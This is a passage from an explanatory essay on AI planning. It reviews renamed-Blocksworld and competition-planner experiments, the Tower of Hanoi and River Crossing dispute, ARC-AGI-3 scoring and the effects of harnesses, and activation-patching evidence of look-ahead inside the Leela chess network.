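Replacing the names consistently leaves the states, the legal moves and the shortest plan unchanged, and a classical planner does just as well as before. But the change removes help that a language model gets from the ordinary names. The model has read a great deal of text in which people pick things up, hold them and put them down, so those names suggest the next action before it has worked anything out.

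### Early failures

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues applied this test to language models in 2023. The Blocksworld problems in their benchmark, PlanBench, are small, with at most five blocks, and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Models were unreliable even with the familiar names, and they failed almost completely after renaming. Some early models solved none of the renamed tasks. The researchers concluded that the models retrieved something resembling a plan without tracking how each action changes the state. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan by themselves because they have no internal world model, but that they can usefully propose ideas for a program to check.

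That interpretation was reasonable for models that could not rearrange five blocks once the blocks had odd names, but it no longer describes the best models.

### Frontier models against competition planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp repeated the test on much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (first version November 2025, newer models added in 2026). They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. They wrote new tasks, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks. In Miconic a lift carries passengers to their floors, in Childsnack the solver makes sandwiches for children with allergies, and in Sokoban an agent pushes boxes onto targets.

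Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. Its prompt contained the two PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. A validation program checked every plan, and valid plans of any length counted. Three classical planners attempted the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task: LAMA, which earlier studies had used as a baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the competition. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects.

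| Solver | Solved with names (of 360) | Solved without names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | none |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
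| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |

Every model that could solve any tasks solved fewer when meaningless strings replaced the names, so familiar words do help. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 of the renamed tasks, three fewer than the best classical planner. It also wrote far more reasoning on these tasks, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). Because the models worked through the problems in long written reasoning, we can learn little from their scores about whether a network can plan within a single forward pass. The results date from early 2026, and companies have released stronger models since. If the trend continues, newer models may lose even less to renaming.

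The totals combine domains with very different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks with the names kept in Spanner, where an agent collects tools and tightens nuts, while the best planner solved 38. In Rovers, where several vehicles divide the work of collecting samples and images, it solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. In Sokoban, it solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models excel where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. In Sokoban, some mistakes can't be undone, because the agent can't pull a box out of a corner.

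The models' reasoning text in Blocksworld fits this observation. Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up, a well-known routine that always works. A model that follows it has to keep track of hundreds of blocks and predict the effects of each move, but it never has to compare alternative sequences of moves. So a valid thousand-step Blocksworld plan is good evidence that a model can apply the rules accurately, but much weaker evidence that it searches.

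### Recognising the puzzle without its name

Renaming leaves a problem's structure intact, and a model may recognise that structure. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on the renamed tasks and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile (robots painting a floor in a pattern), Sokoban and Transport. In Sokoban, for example, it noticed that the rules described pushing things around a grid. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Once a model has recognised Sokoban, it can use anything it learned about Sokoban in training, including solution methods, even though the tasks are new and it can't recall their answers.

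Without names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer tasks in total on each group of domains, falling from 104 to 97 on those it identified and from 141 to 134 on the four it never identified. If its success without names depended on recognition, its score should have collapsed on those four. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recall of known domains can't account for the model's ability, and that seems right for the four it didn't identify.

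The two groups were not equally hard, so the comparison does not show that recognition is useless. The same calculations for two other models make this clear.

| Model | Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport: with names → without | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner: with names → without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

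GPT-5 lost 41 per cent of its tasks on the domains that Gemini identified and 17 per cent on the others. DeepSeek-R1 lost 76 and 24 per cent respectively. So names seem to matter less anyway in the four domains that Gemini never identified. Gemini may have held up on the other four because it recognised them or because it is better at handling arbitrary symbols, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

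Small differences in these tables also deserve little weight. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks without names than with them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks. Random strings are unlikely to make a problem easier, and the models attempted each task only once, so these gains are probably chance. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public interface to Gemini shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the model may have recognised a domain even when the visible reasoning never named it.

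All eight domains come from a public competition, so a model's training data may have included their rules or discussions of how to solve them. A better test of general planning would use newly invented rules, ideally unlike those of any familiar puzzle. Games whose rules the player has to discover go even further.

### Scrambling the names by degrees

Debnath and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the renaming test on a weaker, open-weight model, Qwen 2.5-72B. They gave it 40 Blocksworld tasks that a simple search program had already solved, and replaced an increasing share of the predicate and action names with meaningless tokens. Because the tasks stayed the same, any change in the score must come from the names or from chance.

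| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model never declined to answer. It wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold. With only 40 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the first and last rows overlap slightly (52 to 80 per cent and 26 to 55 per cent).

This result looks much worse for language models than Gemini's 6 per cent loss, and the tasks were far easier. Debnath and colleagues used instances with at most eight blocks and shortest plans of at most ten steps. The main reason for the difference is probably the model. Qwen could output at most 2,048 tokens and was told to reason through the state changes but return only the final list of actions, while Gemini could use tens of thousands of tokens for reasoning. Qwen was a poor planner even with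 names, and in a separate test it solved none of 40 tasks in Logistics, a delivery domain. Its result is not unusual for a weaker model, since it lost 41 per cent of its successes, the same proportion that DeepSeek-R1 lost on the competition tasks. On Blocksworld alone, Corrêa's models range from DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 19 tasks solved to 3, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fell from 34 to 31.

On separately generated sets of tasks, the same Qwen model solved 30 per cent of ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 35 per cent of fully renamed ones. Debnath and colleagues say they cannot explain this result. They did not test frontier models and make no claims about them.

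### Losing the plan or losing the names

A model that fails a renamed problem may have been relying on the original names instead of planning. Or it may be able to plan but confuse the new names, as a person might when playing chess with pieces called "drix" and "lome". Obadinma and Zhu (2026) tried to distinguish these two explanations in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*.

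They described the tasks in ordinary language instead of PDDL and renamed them in three ways, using random English words, deceptive names that a small language model invented on request, and names from the same model after they had trained it by trial and error to make a stronger model fail. A symbolic solver checked that every renamed task still had a solution. DeepSeek-R1 solved 89 per cent of Blocksworld tasks with normal names, 56 per cent with random words and 33 per cent with names from the trained model. On a grid task in which an agent fetches a key to unlock a door, its scores under the same three conditions were 83, 73 and 14 per cent. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was not used in training the small model, fell from 93 to 16 per cent on the grid task. A model can therefore score much higher with random names than with names chosen to make it fail, so a single random renaming gives only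 a rough idea of how much it depends on words.

Next they asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess what each name meant from the description of the task. It recovered most of the meanings, even for vocabularies that had made it fail, and when the researchers added its guesses to the task description, it planned successfully at a high rate. The model could evidently work out the rules but struggled to do so while also planning.

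Obadinma and Zhu interpret this as a gap between understanding a task and planning in it. That suggests some failures on renamed problems come from the burden of decoding and shouldn't be counted as failures to plan. But besides removing that burden, the translation turned an unfamiliar problem back into a familiar one, so the model could also have succeeded by using routines it had learned for blocks and keys. Translating the random strings into short, consistent, easily remembered names unrelated to the domain could help separate the two explanations.

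### Making the puzzle bigger

A second way to test for general methods is to make the problems larger. Someone who understands how to solve a puzzle with five pieces can usually solve it with ten, given time and paper, while rules of thumb that fit small cases may fail on larger ones. This idea led to a heated dispute in June 2025.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles at increasing sizes, with 25 attempts at each size. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles were Blocksworld and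 one about swapping rows of checkers.

Every model's accuracy fell to near zero on every puzzle beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at five discs (31 moves) and began to fail at around eight (255 moves). The models also wrote less reasoning near the size where their accuracy collapsed, although most were well below their token limits. Giving a model the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models lacked generalisable reasoning.

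In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiments measured practical limits, because long solutions can exceed the number of tokens a model may write, and that the automatic grading couldn't tell whether a model had run out of tokens or reasoned badly. The reply exists in two versions. The version by Opus and Lawsen (2025), which credits the AI model Claude Opus as first author, claims that the Hanoi tests systematically exceeded the token limits at the points where models failed. The version under Lawsen's name alone describes only a "risk" of exceeding them.

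If a move takes about ten tokens to write, which is a guess, a full solution needs around 2,500 tokens for eight discs, 41,000 for twelve and 82,000 for thirteen. The 64,000-token limit would therefore stop any model at thirteen discs and could well stop one at twelve, since the reasoning may already contain the list of moves before the answer repeats it. The limit can't easily explain trouble at eight. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gives some support to this conclusion. It reports a rerun of the Tower of Hanoi with a 30,000-token limit, which no output hit, and infers that token limits were not the main cause of failure. A model might still stop early because a full answer looks too long to write, and its output would then not reach the limit.

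The length of the solutions causes a subtler problem. Suppose a model knows the correct procedure and makes one mistake per thousand moves. It would solve five discs 97 per cent of the time, eight discs 77 per cent, ten discs 36 per cent and twelve discs 2 per cent. The model would be using the same method throughout, but the drop could be mistaken for a collapse of reasoning. Occasional slips would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since the model's trouble would lie in carrying out the steps, not in finding them. But some of the data fit this explanation badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve discs but got past move 100 with ten. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both.

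Lawsen also noticed an error in River Crossing. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the puzzle has a solution only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where k is the boat's capacity. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs, so every instance with six or more pairs was impossible, and failing to solve one was not a model error.

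This doesn't account for the models' failures on smaller instances. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, a puzzle solvable in 11 moves, producing only about four valid moves. On the Tower of Hanoi, it made 31 valid moves in a row. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing examples of this size are rarer on the web. Of their results, this contrast is the hardest to explain by output length, and we would expect it if the model's competence depended on whether its training had included the puzzle.

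The models in that dispute date from early 2025. GPT-5 has since produced a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps, longer than the solution to the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld, mainly varying the size of the problem. In most tasks, each tower held at most one block named in the goal, so they could calculate the length of the shortest plan exactly. Clearing each block above a goal block takes two actions, and placing each goal block except the lowest takes two more. Putting a block with seven others above it onto one with three above it therefore takes 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 = 22 actions.

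Gemini produced shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at around 25. Each planner had only 60 seconds here, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed half an hour. Bohnet and colleagues say the model's plans follow the optimum closely, but they also report that it solved only about 58 per cent of these tasks and only 21 per cent optimally, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

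They then rewrote the tasks as operations on a graph, in which the model detaches and reattaches nodes instead of lifting blocks. This hides the blocks more thoroughly than new names do, although words such as "detach" and "leaf" still carry meaning. Gemini still found shortest plans, but it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150.

The length of the model's reasoning gives a clue to its method. In successful attempts it used about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, whatever the size of the task. A search through many alternatives would normally make the number of tokens grow faster than the length of the plan. A constant number per step fits a procedure that deals with one goal block at a time, by tracing what lies on top of it, clearing that away and moving on. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, so that this procedure was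 no longer the best, Gemini succeeded about as often, but the share of optimal plans fell from 21 to 10 per cent and its valid plans were 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues favour the view that the model simulates the changing state of the blocks as it goes, over the view that it follows a fixed script such as "unstack everything", but they concede they can't rule out the repeated application of a pattern.

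## Unfamiliar games with unstated rules

A PDDL file gives the solver every rule of the problem, and a model may recognise a familiar puzzle in those rules even when the names have been removed. A game with unstated rules is a harder test, because the system has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning before it can plan. Such a game tests whether a system can cope with a new domain, but failure is hard to interpret, because the system may never have worked out the rules it needed in order to plan.

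ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 games of this kind. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions, released it in March 2026. At release, the best AI models scored below 1 per cent, and by November the leading ones scored close to 100 per cent. This increase does not establish whether the models became better at planning.

### The games

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player can press one of a few keys, undo its last action or click on a cell, depending on the game, and nothing changes until it acts. The instructions tell a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to submit a move, but not what the keys do or what winning involves. In one game described in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, one key turns a bucket,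 another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a target picture shown at the top left.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers relied only on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and things fall and bounce. They used no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together.

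Anyone can play 25 of the games. The Foundation keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a prize competition. The private games are harder, and the designers deliberately chose mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games.

### Scoring by actions

A model's score on a level is (h/a)², where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the model takes. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. Reasoning between actions does not lower the score, so a model gains by working out the result of a move without playing it.

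Ten members of the public try each game once, without instructions. Under the April 2026 revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation ranks those who finished each level by their number of actions and uses the middle player's count as the baseline, which is the third player's when four or five people finished. The original baseline was the second-best of the ten players, and a model earned nothing extra for beating it, according to The Decoder's March article *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A level can now earn up to 115 per cent according to the paper's text, but its formula squares the cap, which would allow 132 per cent.

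Later levels count for more, so in the paper's example of a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the fifth is worth a third. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished, so a model that finishes only the first three of five levels gets at most 40 per cent. Testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Finishing the level after that would earn at most 4 per cent of the level's credit, so the cut-off has little effect on the score.

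When the Foundation says that humans solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people finished each one, not that the average score was 100 per cent. OpenAI, whose models the Foundation tests, estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

The rule doesn't distinguish poor exploration from poor planning. Suppose a level takes 10 actions once the player understands it, and the baseline human spends another 10 learning how it works, so h is 20. One model explores for 30 actions and then plays the 10 best moves. Another understands the rules after 10 actions but plans badly and takes 30 more to finish. Both take 40 actions and score 25 per cent. The Foundation estimates the fewest actions each game needs once the player understands it, which would help to separate the two cases, but the official score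 doesn't use that estimate.

### From under 1 per cent to nearly 100

The scores below come from the semi-private games and ARC Prize's own pages. Each score is for a model together with its harness, the software that supplies the model's inputs, memory and tools during a test.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
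| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The March figure uses the revised rule. Under the original rule, Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37, so the order of the models at such low scores means little. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that a short testing window allowed only one reasoning-effort setting for that model, so its score of 30.16 per cent may not have been its best.

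The later figures need more care because ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, doesn't name the harness behind each one. Its 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run, not the Standard one, so the high scores that follow may also come from runs with extra support for the model's memory. Even so, scores vary widely between models. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent in November on ARC-AGI-2, an older test in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

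Scores of a few per cent are weak evidence of understanding. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning entry scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games using a small network that predicted which actions would change the picture. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the top two entries tried as many actions as possible in the hope of hitting a winning combination by chance.

### Mistaking new games for old ones

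ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, to find out why the models were failing. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was that a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped it, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target. ARC Prize attributes this to a missing world model. It could equally be a failure to plan, since a player that can't form a sequence of actions would also fail to combine two it understands.

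Models also mistook new games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Sokoban, Frogger, Pong and Breakout. A model would form a theory of the whole game from a slight visual resemblance, then waste actions testing what the theory implied. GPT-5.5 played one game, which depends on combinations of keys, as if it were Breakout. This looks like a heuristic learned in one domain and misapplied in another, but a capable planner with the wrong world model would also fail, because it would be planning for Breakout.

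Models sometimes won a level while misunderstanding the rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push things, but it kept to its theory and never recovered. Completing a level therefore does not prove that a model has worked out the rules, just as good routes on the Manhattan map did not prove that the map was accurate.

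The two models also failed differently. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 more often identified the right idea but didn't stick to it. In a game based on mirrored movement, it identified the mirroring but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize doesn't say how often each failure occurred. GPT-5.5 also didn't return its reasoning in the official runs, so the analysts reran it in a mode meant to draw out explicit descriptions of the game. Those descriptions may differ from whatever produced its official score.

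### How much was lost memory

GPT-5.5's wavering may have another explanation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the model's early moves.

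OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the model's reasoning from one action to the next and summarising old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output, because it no longer had to interpret the game afresh on every turn. It solved all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

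A model that loses its reasoning after each move might well consider Tetris on one turn and Pong on the next. The harness could therefore have caused some of what ARC Prize diagnosed in GPT-5.5 as a failure to settle on a theory. Lost memory is a worse explanation for Opus 4.7's errors, since that model kept a theory for too long.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, and it ran this comparison on the public games. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. In September, however, ARC Prize itself tested GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of setup. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests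 and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With notes alone, Astra scored higher the more it reasoned. With its reasoning preserved, it scored about 98 per cent or more at all four levels of effort. In the Standard harness, it probably spent much of its effort repeating reasoning it had already done. The model was the same throughout, so the 36-point gap at maximum effort can't come from a difference in its ability to find rules or to plan.

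The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The Provider Adapter returns the model's own earlier thinking, much as a person playing the same game would remember theirs, and doesn't tell the model anything about the games. The 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing models on equal terms, but 99.9 per cent is more informative about whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game and plan in it.

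### A harness that carried over to one game

A harness can also contain strategies that its designers worked out for the model, which makes a high score weaker evidence of the model's own ability. Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at only three public games, then tested the harnesses on all 25. A team at Duke University built one that let the model run Python code to retrieve and transform information from its own history. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with Duke's. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

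Both games were unseen when the researchers built the harness, since TR87 was not among the three games they worked from. The results therefore don't show that performance on seen games fails to carry over to unseen ones, though *ARC-AGI-3* presents them as clear evidence of this and The Decoder described them as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one. The harness carried over to one new game and not to another, which still counts against calling it a general method. The successful game does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and submit moves well enough to play at least one game almost perfectly.

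Scores on the public games are also weak evidence, because anyone can study those games before designing a harness. To show this, the Foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent by replaying human moves.

### Who does the planning?

Some developers go further and have the model write the game's rules as a program. The model plays a few moves, then writes code that takes a frame and an action and predicts the next frame. The harness runs the code on every move made so far, and the model corrects the code wherever a prediction is wrong. When the code reproduces the whole record, the system can try long sequences of moves in the code and then play only one that wins there. Moves tried in the code don't count towards the score. NVIDIA describes a system called Tycho as explicitly building a world model as a program, and contrasts it with NVIDIA's own agent, which interacts with the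 game directly.

The combined system plans. But if an ordinary search program explores the sequences, the network supplies the world model and the search program does the planning, much as a classical planner does with a PDDL file. This shows that the network can discover the rules of an unfamiliar game, which is impressive, but not that it can search.

In other systems, the model does more of the planning. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, reports a score of 99.95 per cent for a setup in which Opus 5 writes a plan to a file. A separate program checks and executes the plan and logs what happened, including any bad moves, before the model writes the next one. Unless the model also writes a solver, it chooses between sequences of moves in its own reasoning. Astra seems to have worked in a similar way without the external file. ARC Prize observed it turning games into compact sets of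 logical rules, with a shorthand it had invented for tracking the state and planning actions. As with the PDDL tasks, success through long written reasoning is little evidence for or against look-ahead within a single forward pass.

The harness also affects scores too much for us to credit the network alone. A forum post by westurner quotes the makers of Schema, a specialised harness, as reporting 95.35 per cent on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, far more than OpenAI got by preserving the model's memory.

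One way to separate rule discovery from planning is to give a model written manuals for the games. Bedi (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 scored 100 on the public games, winning all 183 levels, and that Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 by learning from manuals GPT-5.6 had written. If a model can play almost perfectly once another has explained the game, its main difficulty was probably finding the rules, and it could plan well enough once it knew them. But if the manuals included strategies or winning moves for particular levels, Gemini may have been following instructions instead of planning. Manuals that give only the rules would make a cleaner test, provided the harness also preserves the model's reasoning, because the remaining failures would then mostly be planning failures.

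The plans are often short. In one public ARC-AGI-3 game, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth takes about 50. A model could do very well on ARC-AGI-3 by finding the rules quickly and still be mediocre at search in a puzzle like Sokoban, where some mistakes are permanent.

### Training on the genre

ARC-AGI-3 tests new domains only if its games are new to the model. Companies now know what the games look like and can train on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could ask a model to invent and solve tasks in the style of the test, keep the solutions that pass an automatic check, and train the model on the reasoning behind them. Repeated millions of times, this would cover the space of possible tasks so densely that the model would hardly have to adapt to the private test tasks.

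The Foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The earlier tests use those colours, but the prompt hadn't mentioned the tests or the colour scheme. This shows that the model knew the format well, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the private tasks.

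Claude Opus 5 was the first model whose ARC-AGI-3 score raised the same suspicion. Anthropic developed it after the format became public and hasn't explained the jump in its score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that jump with results on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

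In one Witness game, built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it must have inferred them from the opening picture and what it already knew about similar puzzles. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on genre-specific data, but acknowledges that one can't tell from Witness what Anthropic trained on.

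Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, disputed how much this shows. He pointed out that the conventional puzzle may not test novelty, and that a drop on one unusual game could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did improve across Witness more broadly, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

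Kamradt is right that one game can't settle the matter. The difference between the overall gains is stronger evidence, and it suggests that familiarity with the genre probably helps to some extent. But training on similar games could teach a model general habits rather than specific answers, such as trying each key once, looking for a target picture and expecting a coloured bar to count the remaining moves. It could also teach the model to recognise common mechanics. These habits would help the model find the rules of any game in the same style more quickly, but they wouldn't make it a better planner and might be of little use outside that style.

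A private game would then be a new combination of rules from a family the model had practised, rather than a new map with known rules or a wholly new domain. The Foundation's check that no short program solves two games rules out a single trick that works everywhere, but not a large store of mechanics. A model with enough of them could treat most new games as recombinations. Ning expects training to broaden in this way as researchers add more edge cases, and compares it with coding, where models first saturated simple tests and then became useful on a much wider range of work.

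The scores since September don't resolve this. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 96 per cent within about ten weeks, as we would expect if every company had trained on the genre, or if their models had improved generally and ARC Prize had begun to preserve their reasoning. The research institute Epoch AI takes a different precaution in *Mystery Game Puzzles*, a test of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with a single best next move. Epoch keeps the game's identity secret to make targeted training harder, but a model may have learned a good deal about how to play it from the original game.

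## Look-ahead inside a chess network

The models that now do well on ARC-AGI-3 write out long reasoning between moves, so their scores are weak evidence about what a network can work out in a single forward pass. Chess is better suited to this question because some chess networks play strongly with one pass per move. Conventional chess programs can also calculate the best line of play, so researchers know which future moves to look for inside the network.

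Most of this research concerns Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally pairs a neural network with a search program. The network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and the search program uses its output to explore lines of play. Such networks also play well without the search program, which is the starting point of AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), an interview with the researcher who led the main study. Below, "Leela" means the network alone, and a "move" is one player's turn, so White's move, Black's reply and White's next move count as three.

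### One token per square

Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, much as a language model treats pieces of text. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each square, and every layer updates all 64 lists. It scores each possible move using only the final lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

Leela's score for the immediate move depends on that move's squares, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

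Squares exchange information through attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that let each token draw on the others. Leela has 24 heads in each layer, 360 in all. Each head gives a weight to each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, and a large weight means that one square takes in a lot of information from the other. A forward pass has about 1.5 million of these weights, and researchers can set any of them to zero.

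### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Even people play many positions by habit, so Jenner and colleagues needed positions where habit was likely to fail. They began with 900,000 tactical puzzles from the chess site Lichess. In each puzzle only one move wins, and the database gives the best line of play for both sides. They used only puzzles whose lines were at least three moves long.

They then discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave any of the player's moves in the best line more than 10 per cent probability. They also discarded puzzles in which the full network gave any of those moves less than 50 per cent, because a network that misses the solution can't be expected to represent it. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, because nobody could reliably predict the third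 move if the opponent had several good replies. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in forty.

In one position, White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. Black's only legal move is to take the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the file in front of the king. White then moves a rook to h4 and gives checkmate. White therefore gives up a knight on the first move for a checkmate on the third, counting Black's capture as the second.

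Activation patching also needs a second, altered board for each puzzle. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10 per cent but hardly changed the probability the small network gave it, then chose the one that altered the small network's output least. In the knight puzzle, the altered board has a pawn on h6, between the rook's landing square and the king. The pawn blocks the checkmate, so the sacrifice no longer works, although the board looks almost the same.

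Leela normally receives the previous seven positions along with the current one, but an altered board has no such history. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the network further until it played equally well from the current board alone.

### The third move's landing square

Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. They then measured how far the log odds of the right move fell, where the log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

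In the early layers, overwriting the altered square (h6 in the example) did the most damage, as expected, since the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, the landing square of the first move (g6) mattered most, since the network reads the move's score from there. In between, the landing square of the third move (h4) stood out. In layer 10, with layers numbered from 0, overwriting it cut the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. A cut of that size would lower a move's probability from 50 per cent to about 13 per cent.

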